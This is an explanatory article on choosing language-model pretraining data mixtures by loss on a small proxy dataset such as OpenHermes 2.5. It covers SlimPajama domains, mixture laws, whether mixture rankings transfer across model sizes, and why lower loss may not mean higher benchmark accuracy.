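# Choosing a pretraining data mixture by its loss on a small high-quality dataset, and whether lower loss there means better benchmark scores

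## Training mixtures, loss and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The network processes billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but most of the knowledge it uses comes from pretraining.

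A domain is a source or category of text, and SlimPajama, a public training set, has seven of them. The chip maker Cerebras built it in 2023 from RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA models. According to Cerebras' *SlimPajama* (2023), removing very short documents and near-duplicates cut the collection from 1.21 trillion tokens to 627 billion. The shares below come from the dataset's page, Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B*, and the token counts are those shares multiplied by the total.

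| Domain | Contents | Share | Tokens available | Tokens in a 150-billion-token run at these shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 52.2% | 327 billion | 78 billion |
| C4 | Web pages, filtered separately | 26.7% | 167 billion | 40 billion |
| GitHub | Computer code | 5.2% | 33 billion | 7.8 billion |
| arXiv | Scientific papers | 4.6% | 29 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Books | Books | 4.2% | 26 billion | 6.3 billion |
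| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 3.8% | 24 billion | 5.7 billion |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers | 3.3% | 21 billion | 5.0 billion |

The division of training data into domains is partly arbitrary. SlimPajama lists C4 and Common Crawl separately, although C4 is a filtered portion of Common Crawl, and this web text makes up nearly four fifths of the dataset. *LinMix* (2026) uses much finer domains, sorting web pages into 24 topics or into 288 combinations of topic and format. A third version adds mathematics and 15 programming languages to the 24 topics, for a total of 40 domains. The list of domains also changes during model development as teams add, split and revise datasets, and *Olmix* (2026) is mainly about this problem.

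A data mixture is a list of non-negative weights, one per domain, that sum to one and set each domain's share of the training tokens. SlimPajama has seven domains, so its mixture is h = (h₁, …, h₇). During training, the next piece of text comes from domain i with probability hᵢ.

The simplest choice is the token-proportional mixture, which uses each domain in proportion to how much text it contains. Little thought goes into the resulting proportions. Common Crawl fell from 72.6% of RedPajama to 52.2% of SlimPajama because deduplication removed 64% of its bytes and only 2% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's 3.8% share of SlimPajama was not chosen deliberately either.

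The mixture matters because the token budget is fixed, so each extra token of Wikipedia displaces a token of something else. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) therefore treats the choice as a constrained allocation problem. With a budget of 150 billion tokens, equal weights take 21.4 billion from every domain. Compared with proportional weights, that nearly quadruples the Wikipedia text the model trains on and cuts Common Crawl from 78 billion tokens to 21 billion. It is also slightly more text than StackExchange has, so the model would begin to repeat that domain. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes both proportional and equal weights as strong baselines that need no extra compute. One compromise between them raises each proportional weight to the power 1/T and rescales. With T = 2, Common Crawl drops to 32%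 of the tokens and Wikipedia rises to 8.6%.

Adding more text from high-quality sources does not always raise benchmark scores. In *DataComp-LM*, a public testbed for comparing training sets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) replaced a third of a web-only training set with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. Scores rose when the web text was poorly filtered and fell when it was well filtered.

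### Loss and perplexity

Training minimizes the loss, here the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text is "Paris is in France" and the model, given "Paris", assigns probability 1/2 to "is", then 1/4 to "in", then 1/8 to "France". The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39.

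Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4. On average, the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If further training doubles the probability of "France" to 1/4, the loss falls to 1.16 and the perplexity to about 3.2. *LinMix* uses a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of 10.8.

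We can compare two models' losses on the same text, but losses on different domains aren't directly comparable. Some text is inherently harder to predict, so a loss of 2 may be excellent on one domain and poor on another. For example, no amount of training lets a model predict the digits in a list of phone numbers.

That text should be held-out data, meaning the developers kept it out of training. A model can lower its loss on passages it has trained on by memorising them, which reveals little about how it handles new ones. Cerebras held out two portions of SlimPajama, of 500 million tokens each, and removed overlapping documents from the training data.

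### Benchmarks and how they rank models

People usually care less about a model's loss than about whether it can answer questions or complete tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so testers commonly put a few solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern. This is called few-shot testing. A test with five examples is "5-shot", and one with no examples is "0-shot".

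*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known benchmark in this literature. It has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects, so random guessing scores 25%. The score depends on the testing software as well as on the model. Li and colleagues compared scoring by the probability of each answer letter alone with scoring by the probability of the whole answer. Models with about a billion parameters stayed near 25% under the first method and rose above it under the second. Small models are practical to train by the dozen when comparing mixtures, but a test on which they all guess cannot separate good mixtures from bad ones, even though the models' losses may still differ.

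Li and colleagues built CORE, a summary score over 22 tasks chosen because they give a steady signal even for small models. The tasks include grade-school science exams (ARC), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), reading comprehension (SQuAD, BoolQ), *Jeopardy!*-style trivia, and six tasks from the BIG-bench collection. HellaSwag counts as two of the 22, once with no solved examples (0-shot) and once with ten (10-shot). In total, fourteen tasks are 10-shot, one is 3-shot and seven are 0-shot.

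Raw accuracies on such a collection would be awkward to combine, since guessing earns 50% on a yes-or-no task, 25% with four options and practically nothing when the model must write the answer itself. CORE therefore rescales each task so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.6 on a four-option task and 0.4 on a two-option one. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The 22 tasks don't include MMLU or any test of writing programs or solving mathematical word problems, so a mixture that does well on CORE may do badly at code. CORE is an average over tasks, but *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune et al., 2025) reports the median over the same tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with CORE scores.

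Researchers use Spearman's rank correlation coefficient to measure how closely two metrics agree about which models are better. It compares only the order of the models, and is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. For n models, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models, each trained on a different mixture, rank A, B, C, D by loss and A, C, B, D by CORE, from best to worst. The ranks of B and C each differ by one place, so the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

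Many papers correlate the loss itself with the score, so perfect agreement appears as −1, because lower loss is better. The term "rank correlation" is also used loosely. Li and colleagues report a high rank correlation between small and large training runs, but their statistic is Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The number of models matters too. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers Spearman's correlation by 0.2 with four models but by less than 0.002 with twenty.

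### OpenHermes and its reputation

Several studies judge mixtures by loss on OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and requests with written answers. Willison's note on its release, *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5*, describes more than a million examples that the developer Teknium curated from a number of sources to fine-tune the Hermes family of chat models. Most of the text is synthetic, meaning that other language models generated it. An earlier OpenHermes set had 242,000 entries, primarily from GPT-4, according to teknium in *OpenHermes-7B*.

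Machine-written answers gained a reputation as high-quality text partly because the Hermes models ranked well on public leaderboards. DataComp-LM gives a better reason to count them as high quality. To pick good pages out of a web crawl, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words, to tell 200,000 good documents from 200,000 random web pages. For the good documents, they tried Wikipedia, a collection of web pages, a blend of these with books, and a half-and-half mix of OpenHermes 2.5 and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When they kept the top tenth of pages, filtering with the OpenHermes mix scored 3.5 CORE points higher than the best of the other options. Human judgements of quality were of little use for the same purpose.

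"High-quality" web pages here are those that resemble OpenHermes or Reddit explanations, and they make good training text for models that will be tested on question-and-answer benchmarks. Using OpenHermes to evaluate models also assumes that a model that predicts its text well will do well on the benchmarks. Shukor and colleagues give this as their rationale, writing that performance on the dataset "should be a proxy of performance on downstream tasks". This is a reasonable guess, but the filter's success doesn't prove it.

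### Two objectives

A developer with many candidate mixtures needs some rule for which one is best. Benchmark scores are the obvious rule, but Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, point out that tuning a mixture on them can take thousands of trained models and may fit it too closely to the chosen tests. Most methods therefore use loss. Write Lᵢ(h) for the loss, on held-out text from domain i, of a model trained with mixture h, and L_P(h) for the same model's loss on a proxy dataset P, a small held-out set whose loss stands in for the abilities one wants. With k training domains the two objectives are:

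- **Average-loss objective:** choose h to minimise (1/k) × (L₁(h) + … + L_k(h)).
- **Proxy-loss objective:** choose h to minimise L_P(h).

The average-loss objective counts the loss on each of SlimPajama's seven domains equally, although Common Crawl holds about fourteen times as much text as Wikipedia. When the objective is loss on OpenHermes, a domain gets weight only to the extent that training on it helps the model predict OpenHermes. Shukor and colleagues fitted a formula to small runs on SlimPajama and used it to choose a mixture for each objective. The average-loss mixture gave Wikipedia 17% of the tokens, while the OpenHermes mixture gave it none, which they raised by hand to 1%.

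Early automatic methods chose mixture weights using losses on the training domains. The standard example is DoReMi (2023), which uses no benchmark or outside dataset. Xie and colleagues first trained a small reference model. They then trained a second small model, continually shifting the weights towards the domains where its loss was furthest above the reference model's. This gap, called the excess loss, accounts for some domains being harder to predict than others. The method minimises the worst excess loss over all the domains, and the average of the weights over the second model's training becomes the mixture for the large model. The main test used the Pile, an 825 GiB English-language collection of 22 sources whose creators had set the default weights by judgement (*The Pile*, 2021). Later researchers fitted formulas, called mixture laws, that predict loss from the weights. These formulas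 can just as easily predict loss on a dataset outside the mixture.

The word "proxy" is confusing in this literature because papers use it for different things. Xie and colleagues, and the survey by Chen and colleagues, use "proxy model" for a small model that replaces the large one during the search for a mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses the term for merged models. It trains one model per dataset, then merges their parameters in the proportions of a candidate mixture to approximate a model trained on that mixture. Shukor and colleagues use "proxy" for a dataset. Below, "proxy" refers only to the dataset, and the small model is called a "small search model". Many studies use both, measuring the losses of small search models on a proxy dataset, and each substitution adds its own error.

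Choosing a mixture by proxy loss relies on two assumptions. The first is that the mixture that looked best in the search will also give the full-size model a lower proxy loss than other mixtures would. This can fail because large models or long training runs respond to the weights differently from small models or short runs. The second is that the lower proxy loss will bring higher benchmark scores. This can fail even if the first assumption holds, for instance if the model has mainly become better at predicting the tone and layout of chatbot answers. A disappointing benchmark score does not show which assumption failed, so each has to be tested separately.

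## How a mixture is fitted to a proxy dataset

Choosing a mixture by proxy loss puts one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary training with given weights h, which produces a model with parameters θ. The outer one is the choice of h itself, judged on the proxy dataset P:

- Inner problem: θ*(h) is the θ that minimises h₁L₁(θ) + … + h_kL_k(θ).
- Outer problem: h* is the mixture that minimises L_P(θ*(h)).

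The proxy dataset P affects the model only through the mixture weights h. Seven domains give six free weights, because all seven must sum to one. Testing each new h means training another model, and a grid that varies the seven weights in steps of 10% has 8,008 points. There is also no simple way to compute the gradient of the final loss with respect to h, since a slightly larger Wikipedia share affects every step of training. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, note that nested optimization problems of this type are hard in worst-case theory as well as in practice.

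Developers therefore replace the inner problem with something cheaper, most often a mixture law.

### The additive and joint laws

Shukor and colleagues begin with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training. The standard one, known as the Chinchilla law, is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α shrinks as the model grows and B/D^β shrinks as training gets longer, at rates set by α and β. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

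To this they add a term for the mixture:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_kh_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on one target, such as OpenHermes, and each target has its own constants. Cᵢ measures how useful domain i is for predicting that target. A larger Cᵢ increases the sum in the denominator, which lowers the loss. The exponent γᵢ controls how quickly the returns from a domain diminish. With γᵢ = 0.5, a domain needs four times the share to contribute twice as much, whereas with γᵢ = 1 its contribution is proportional to its share. For seven domains the formula has 19 constants.

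This is called the additive law because the mixture term is added to the terms for model size N and token count D. The best mixture is therefore the same for every N and D. If the law is right, a developer can find that mixture with small models and use it for a large one.

Their joint law drops that restriction. It replaces the constants A and B with quantities that depend on the mixture:

- A^h = (C₁ᴬh₁ + … + C_kᴬh_k)^γᴬ
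- B^h = (C₁ᴮh₁ + … + C_kᴮh_k)^γᴮ

In the additive law described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, the mixture changes only the lower limit that the loss approaches. In the joint law, it also changes how much the model gains from more data or more parameters, so the best mixture for a 1B-parameter model can differ from the best one for a 7B model. The joint law has 33 constants for seven domains and contains the additive law as a special case. When properly fitted, it therefore always matches the runs used for fitting at least as well as the additive law does, but it may do worse on new runs.

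### From small runs to a mixture

For the language-model experiments, Shukor and colleagues trained models of 412M, 834M, 1.1B and 1.4B parameters on SlimPajama. They trained the smallest size on 60 mixtures and the largest on 20, with runs of 4 to 46 billion tokens. They took the mixtures from an evenly spaced grid in which every domain had a share of at least 0.1. They kept the learning rate (the size of each training update) constant so that a single run gave a usable loss at many token counts. Lowering the rate towards the end of training, as is usual, gives only one usable loss per run.

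They recorded the loss on the target at each of these points. A developer can reuse the same small models for other targets by measuring their loss on OpenHermes, Wikipedia or a set of exam questions and fitting a separate law to each.

Fitting means finding the constants that bring the formula's predictions closest to the recorded losses. Shukor and colleagues measured closeness with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but increases only linearly for large ones, so a few odd runs do not dominate the fit. Because a search over this many constants can easily stop at a poor solution, they started it from random points and used basin-hopping, which makes random jumps between rounds of local improvement.

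The next step is to minimise the fitted formula over h. This takes almost no compute, because no model is involved any more. They used mirror descent, which repeats one update:

new hᵢ ∝ hᵢ × exp(−η × ∂L/∂hᵢ)

Here ∂L/∂hᵢ is the rate at which predicted loss changes as domain i's share increases, and η is a small step size. The update multiplies each weight by a positive factor, so no weight can become negative, and then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one.

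Finally, they trained a 7B model on the resulting mixture for 150 billion tokens. That run used a falling learning rate, which the law had not been fitted to. They checked separately whether this mattered. On four domains of the Pile, the mixture with the lowest average loss was 34/17/32/17 with a constant learning rate and 35/18/30/17 with a falling one.

One weakness of the OpenHermes mixture is that some of its weights are outside the range the law was fitted to. The small runs gave each of the seven domains at least 10% of the tokens, so none could have more than 40%. Four of the weights in the OpenHermes mixture are below 10%, including Wikipedia's, which the fit put at zero. When γᵢ is below 1, the predicted loss falls very steeply as the first tokens from a domain are added, so a weight of zero suggests that the fitted Cᵢ for Wikipedia was close to zero or its exponent was not below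 1.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test the laws, Shukor and colleagues predicted the losses of 3B models trained on four mixtures. The errors below are averages of |predicted − actual| / actual.

| Target | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
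| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The additive law, which was used to choose the mixtures for the 7B models, is better on five of the seven domains. Its average is slightly worse only because of Wikipedia and arXiv.

An error of 4.45% should be compared with how much the mixture changes the loss. Belenki and colleagues trained 1B models on the same seven domains. Moving from proportional to equal weights lowered the loss on Wikipedia from 2.37 to 2.18, or about 8%, and raised the loss on C4 by about 4%. The error on C4 is tiny compared with these changes, but the error on Wikipedia is more than half the size of the change there. Some of the error may not matter, since an error that is the same for every mixture doesn't change which mixture looks best, but we can't tell how much from an average relative error. The published errors also cover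 only the seven training domains, so we don't know how well the law predicted loss on OpenHermes, the most important target.

The law can be fitted with relatively few mixtures. In separate tests with domains from the Pile, the error stopped improving after about 10 mixtures for four domains and about 20 for six or eight. The experiments with six and eight domains used a single model size, so they tested the law's predictions for new mixtures but not for larger models. *Olmix* also reports that the required number of runs grows in proportion to the number of domains, and it recommends three runs per domain plus three, or 24 for SlimPajama.

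Shukor and colleagues' fitted law also predicts that the best training mixture for a target blend of domains is almost never the target blend itself. They checked many blends of four Pile domains for a 1.3B model trained on 10 billion tokens, and the two matched only when the target was a single domain. Similarly, when the objective was the average loss across SlimPajama's domains, the best training mixture included 25% C4, 18% StackExchange and 8% GitHub, rather than 14.3% of each domain. Equally important domains can need different amounts of text because domains help one another to different degrees and some reach diminishing returns sooner.

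The gain from optimizing a mixture for average loss can be small. When Belenki and colleagues did this with their own method, the resulting 1B model reached an average perplexity of 8.04, against 8.09 for equal weights, a difference of about 0.006 in loss.

### A two-domain example

Suppose there are two training domains and both exponents are 0.5. We can ignore E and the terms for model size and tokens, because in the additive law they are the same for every mixture. This leaves the mixture term, 1/(C₁√h₁ + C₂√h₂).

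The first target is a proxy dataset that resembles the first domain more than the second, with C = (1, 0.5). With this exponent, the best weights are proportional to the squares of the Cs, 1 to 0.25, so the best mixture is 80/20. The sum is then √0.8 + 0.5√0.2 = 1.118, and the mixture term is 1/1.118 = 0.894, compared with 0.943 for a 50/50 mixture. The second target represents everything else the model might have to do, and its Cs are reversed, (0.5, 1).

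| Mixture | Target one | Target two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 80/20 | 0.894 | 1.118 | 1.006 |
| 70/30 | 0.900 | 1.035 | 0.968 |
| 50/50 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| 20/80 | 1.118 | 0.894 | 1.006 |

A developer who minimises loss on target one chooses 80/20, and one who minimises the average chooses 50/50. Going from 50/50 to 80/20 lowers the loss on target one by 0.049 and raises it on target two by 0.175, more than three times as much. That trade is good if the benchmarks resemble target one, but if some of them resemble target two, the model will do worse on those, and the developer can't see this from the proxy loss.

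Even for target one, training only on the more useful domain gives 1.000, which is worse than the 50/50 mixture. This is because the last tokens from that domain add less than the first tokens from the other would.

The loss on target one is also nearly flat around its minimum, so small errors in the fitted weights raise it only slightly. The 70/30 mixture gets about 87% of the gain with about half the downside, which is a reason not to go all the way to the mixture that minimizes the proxy loss.

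Mirror descent reaches the same answer step by step. At 50/50 on target one, the derivatives are −0.63 for the first domain and −0.31 for the second. With a step size of 1, the first weight is multiplied by 1.87 and the second by 1.37, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 58/42. Later steps move the mixture closer to 80/20, where the two derivatives are equal, so both weights grow by the same factor and the rescaling undoes the change.

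### Other ways to predict the loss

An earlier law uses an exponential. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with models of 70M and 160M parameters that they trained on code and web text in five different proportions. After they subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss on each domain changed along a straight line as that domain's share changed. For more domains they tried four formulas and kept this one, which was among the most accurate and had few constants:

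L = c + b × exp(t₁h₁ + … + t_kh_k)

The constant c is the loss that no mixture can remove, b is a positive multiplier, and a negative tᵢ means that more text from domain i lowers the loss on the target. For a single target, the predicted loss is always lowest when every token comes from the domain with the most negative t. Ye and colleagues get balanced mixtures by treating the validation data as a blend of several hidden domains (30 by default), giving each its own exponential and adding the exponentials together. The additive law can favour a balanced mixture without this step because each domain has diminishing returns.

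Each fit of the exponential law also applies to only one model size and training length. To predict losses for a larger model, Ye and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 70M to 410M parameters, on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to 100 billion tokens and then to a 1B-parameter model, and they fitted the exponential law to the extrapolated losses. They trained on text from RedPajama and measured loss on the validation set of the Pile. A 1B model trained on the chosen mixture reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% as many steps.

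Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, make weaker assumptions about how the loss depends on the mixture weights. They trained 512 models of 1M parameters, each on 1 billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 domains of the Pile, and recorded the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's portion of Common Crawl. They then fitted a regression to predict the loss from the weights, using either a linear model or LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees and can capture interactions between domains. Predicting the loss of a million random mixtures takes less than 10 seconds of processor time, so they could search by brute force. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss to reduce the effect of errors in any one prediction.

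Liu and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, fitting to 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better rankings than fitting to 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each, so training more models helped more than training each one longer. They also removed Pile-CC from the training data but still used its loss as the target, which is closer to the situation with OpenHermes, where the target lies outside the mixture. The chosen mixture still gave a lower loss on Pile-CC than the mixtures from other methods.

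Belenki and colleagues begin with only one model per domain, called an expert. Their method, a mixture of data experts, estimates the loss for a mixture by taking a weighted average of the experts' predictions and computing the loss of that average. Suppose the expert trained on Wikipedia gives the next token a probability of 1/2 and the expert trained on code gives it 1/8. With weights of 80% Wikipedia and 20% code, the average is 0.425 and the loss on that token is 0.86. With equal weights, the average is 0.3125 and the loss is 1.16. The experts have to process the proxy dataset only once, because the loss for each new mixture can be calculated from their stored probabilities.

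Belenki and colleagues derive how the average differs from what a model trained on the mixture would predict. An ideal model trained on the whole mixture would weight each expert by its share multiplied by how common the preceding text is in that expert's domain. If the words before the token are 50 times as common in Wikipedia as in code, then at 50/50 the ideal weights are about 98% and 2%, and the probability is 0.49 instead of 0.31. Fixed weights therefore underestimate how well the trained model predicts, by an amount that varies across the text.

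The method averages the expert models' predictions because averaging the parameters of separately pretrained models can give nonsense. In tests with 280M-parameter models, it was used to predict the average SlimPajama loss of 48 mixtures. The expert average alone predicted the loss less accurately than guessing the mean of the earlier runs, but its rank correlation with the true losses was 0.91. It worked best as an additional input to a regression. With 25 mixtures to learn from, a linear regression on the mixture weights alone had a rank correlation of 0.23, and adding the expert estimates raised it to 0.98.

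*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) also trains one low-compute model per domain, but it starts from the nested problem itself. The ideal model for a mixture of texts is the same mixture of the ideal models for each domain. If we had those ideal models, there would be no inner problem to solve, and we would only have to find the weights that give their combined output the lowest loss on the proxy dataset. That problem is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. For real models, *MixMin* proves that the loss of the mixture found this way exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the models' distance from the ideal.

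The result assumes that the domains may differ in what follows a given context but not in which contexts occur. This is true if we treat a whole document as a single outcome with nothing before it, but not if we predict token by token, because code and encyclopedia articles contain very different contexts. Belenki and colleagues found the same gap. The theorem explains why the method would work with good models, but Thudi and colleagues' seven models together used 1% of the compute of one full run with 160M parameters and were probably far from ideal. The resulting mixtures still gave 410M models a lower loss on all four targets than equal or proportional weights did, which the theorem doesn't explain.

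It's hard to say which method predicts best, because each team tends to find that its own does. Shukor and colleagues fitted several formulas to 25 mixtures at one model size and tested them on 59 others. The additive law had errors of 0.12% to 0.19%, compared with 0.21% to 0.44% for Ye and colleagues' exponential law and 0.89% to 1.35% for a linear regression. In Belenki and colleagues' test, the exponential law and a tree-based regression both scored 0.92 at ranking new mixtures. The experiments in *Olmix* suggest that these results disagree because different kinds of formula do best with different numbers of search runs. *Olmix* uses a version of the exponential law, fitted separately for each task.

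### Do rankings survive a change of scale?

All these methods learn from small models, so they depend on the first of the two assumptions behind proxy loss, that a result from the search holds at full size. Liu and colleagues call their version rank invariance, meaning that the losses change as models grow and train for longer but the order of the mixtures stays the same. Under the additive law, the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same at every scale, which is a stronger assumption.

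Liu and colleagues tested this over an unusually large gap in model size. They fitted their regression to the 1M-parameter models and used it to rank 64 new mixtures. They also trained a 1B-parameter model on each of those mixtures for 25 billion tokens. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.97 with LightGBM and 0.88 with linear regression. The mixture that their method picked also had a lower loss at 1B parameters than any of the 64. This matters because a high correlation over random mixtures could hide mistakes among the best few, which are the ones a developer cares about.

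*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* reanalyses the same runs with simpler formulas. A formula in which each domain contributes in proportion to its share recovers most of the ranking of mixtures across scales. Adding a few terms for pairs of domains improves on it, although with only 64 mixtures at 1B parameters, the uncertainty ranges of the two formulas overlap. The ranking in this dataset therefore doesn't depend much on interactions between domains, which may partly explain why it transfers so well.

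The target in all these results was loss on a single web domain. Belenki and colleagues tested whether rankings of mixtures on other targets also transfer from small models to larger ones. They trained models of 70M, 150M, 280M and 510M parameters on the same 55 mixtures and checked how well the smaller models predicted the order at 510M. All the smaller sizes predicted it well for loss on SlimPajama's Common Crawl. They then counted a pair of mixtures as correctly ordered only if the order was right on three averages at once: over the seven SlimPajama domains, over text from question-and-answer tasks, and over both. On this stricter test, the 70M models and models trained only briefly were much less accurate.

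Being right on three measures at once is harder for any model, so some drop in accuracy was inevitable, but the drop was much larger for the smallest models. Most of the parameters in these 70M models are in the embedding table, which stores a vector for each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The rest of the network has only 2.6M parameters. Liu and colleagues leave this table out of their 1M figure, so the smallest models in the two papers are of similar size.

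Belenki and colleagues also compared the best mixtures found with 70M models and with 280M models that trained for longer. They report a cosine similarity of 0.91 and take this as support for using small models. But from the 70M mixture to the 280M mixture, one domain's share rose from 7% to 26% and another's fell from 15% to 4%. If the loss is nearly flat near its minimum, as in the two-domain example, such differences may barely affect it, but the similarity score alone isn't enough to establish this.

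The experiments in *Olmix* support this. They measured the average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense, and mixed 24 topics of web text. Search models with 1M parameters ranked mixtures with a correlation of only 0.73 to 1B models, while models with 15M or more reached over 0.89. Liu and colleagues used a different target and different domains, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with this one. A tiny model can learn enough about web text to show which mixture teaches it fastest, but it may learn almost nothing about answering mathematics questions. Its losses on those questions would then be a poor guide to which mixture would help a larger model.

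The learning rate of the search models matters as well as their size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), search models trained with standard learning rates ranked data recipes with a correlation below 0.75 to the rankings from larger models. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three model designs tested. A poor ranking may therefore come from how the small models were trained, in which case a developer could fix it without training larger ones.

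The evidence that mixture rankings are stable across model sizes is strongest when the target is fixed and the choice is simple. *Domain2Vec* (2025) trained models of 83M and 1.6B parameters on six mixtures of C4 and knowledge-rich text in different proportions. The ranking of the six mixtures on any one validation set was almost the same at both sizes, but it varied greatly between validation sets.

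Some researchers model the effect of scale instead of assuming it doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues extrapolate their losses because other studies had found that rankings change with scale. For the same reason, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, include the interaction between mixture and model size in their law, as Shukor and colleagues do in their joint law. When Shukor and colleagues fitted the joint law to models trained on both text and images, larger models benefited from more plain text, and longer training made documents that interleave text and images less important. But the models they trained on mixtures from the additive law did about as well as those trained on mixtures from the joint law, so these changes in the best mixture mattered little at the sizes they tried.

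None of these transfer tests used an instruction dataset like OpenHermes as the target. The closest targets were the question-and-answer averages used by Belenki and colleagues and in *Olmix*, and the smallest models ranked mixtures badly on those. The OpenHermes search used much larger models, of up to 1.4B parameters, and the final model was five times that size, whereas Liu and colleagues tested transfer between models that differed in size by a factor of a thousand.

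## Why lower loss on the proxy may or may not raise scores: the theory

Mixture laws predict a model's loss, but a developer wants higher benchmark scores. Shukor and colleagues do not model the step between the two. They write that the kind of loss they predict is "known to correlate with downstream task performance", and they suggest predicting scores directly as future work. Spelled out, the argument for choosing a mixture by proxy loss is:

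1. A model's loss on a text is the entropy of the text plus the model's distance from it.
2. The entropy is the same for every model, so of two models, the one with the lower proxy loss is closer to the proxy text.
3. A model that is closer to good text has learned more of the knowledge and reasoning that such text requires.
4. Benchmarks test that knowledge and reasoning.
5. Therefore, the model with the lower proxy loss will score higher on benchmarks.

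Steps 1 and 2 are mathematical and hold for any model, but steps 3 and 4 are claims about language models and tests, and either can fail.

### Loss as entropy plus distance

Let p be the probabilities with which tokens really occur in the proxy text and q the probabilities that the model gives them. Then

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q instead of p. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Suppose "She drinks" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. A perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.69 on that token. A model that gives "tea" 80% and "coffee" 20% has an average loss of 0.92, of which 0.22 is divergence.

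Shukor and colleagues apply this to their additive law in the limit of an unlimited model and unlimited tokens. If h* is the best mixture, the loss with any mixture h is

H(p) + KL(p‖q(h*)) + [KL(p‖q(h)) − KL(p‖q(h*))]

Only the bracket depends on h, and it is zero at the best mixture and positive elsewhere. The fitted constants combine the first two terms, so the law can't separate the randomness of the proxy text from the error that no mixture of the available domains could remove. A given loss on OpenHermes might be close to the entropy of the text, which is the lowest possible loss, or far above it. Comparisons between mixtures are still valid because the entropy cancels.

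For OpenHermes, p mostly describes answers that other language models wrote. A model with low divergence is good at predicting what those models would write, including their mistakes and stock phrases.

### Averages over tokens

Loss counts every token equally, but whether a model gets a benchmark question right often depends on only one or two tokens. For example, the answer might be a single token in a question and solution that total 100 tokens.

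| Model | Average loss on the other 99 tokens | Probability of the right answer | Probability of a wrong rival | Average loss on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.982 |

Model B has the lower loss but gives the wrong answer. Its loss on the answer token is 0.41 higher than A's, but its total loss on the other 99 tokens is 1.98 lower. A reduction of just over 0.004 on each of those 99 tokens would have been enough to offset its higher loss on the answer token.

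Measuring loss on the answer token alone helps but doesn't remove the problem, because that loss depends only on the probability of the correct option, while accuracy depends on which option is most probable. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.40 and that of a wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss falls but the model switches to the wrong answer.

Confidence also matters. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two options and always gives its choice the same probability c. If its accuracy is a, its loss is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). Here is the formula applied to three invented models:

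| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 |

The loss ranks these models in the reverse order of their accuracy. The most accurate one has the highest loss because its loss is 4.6 on each mistake.

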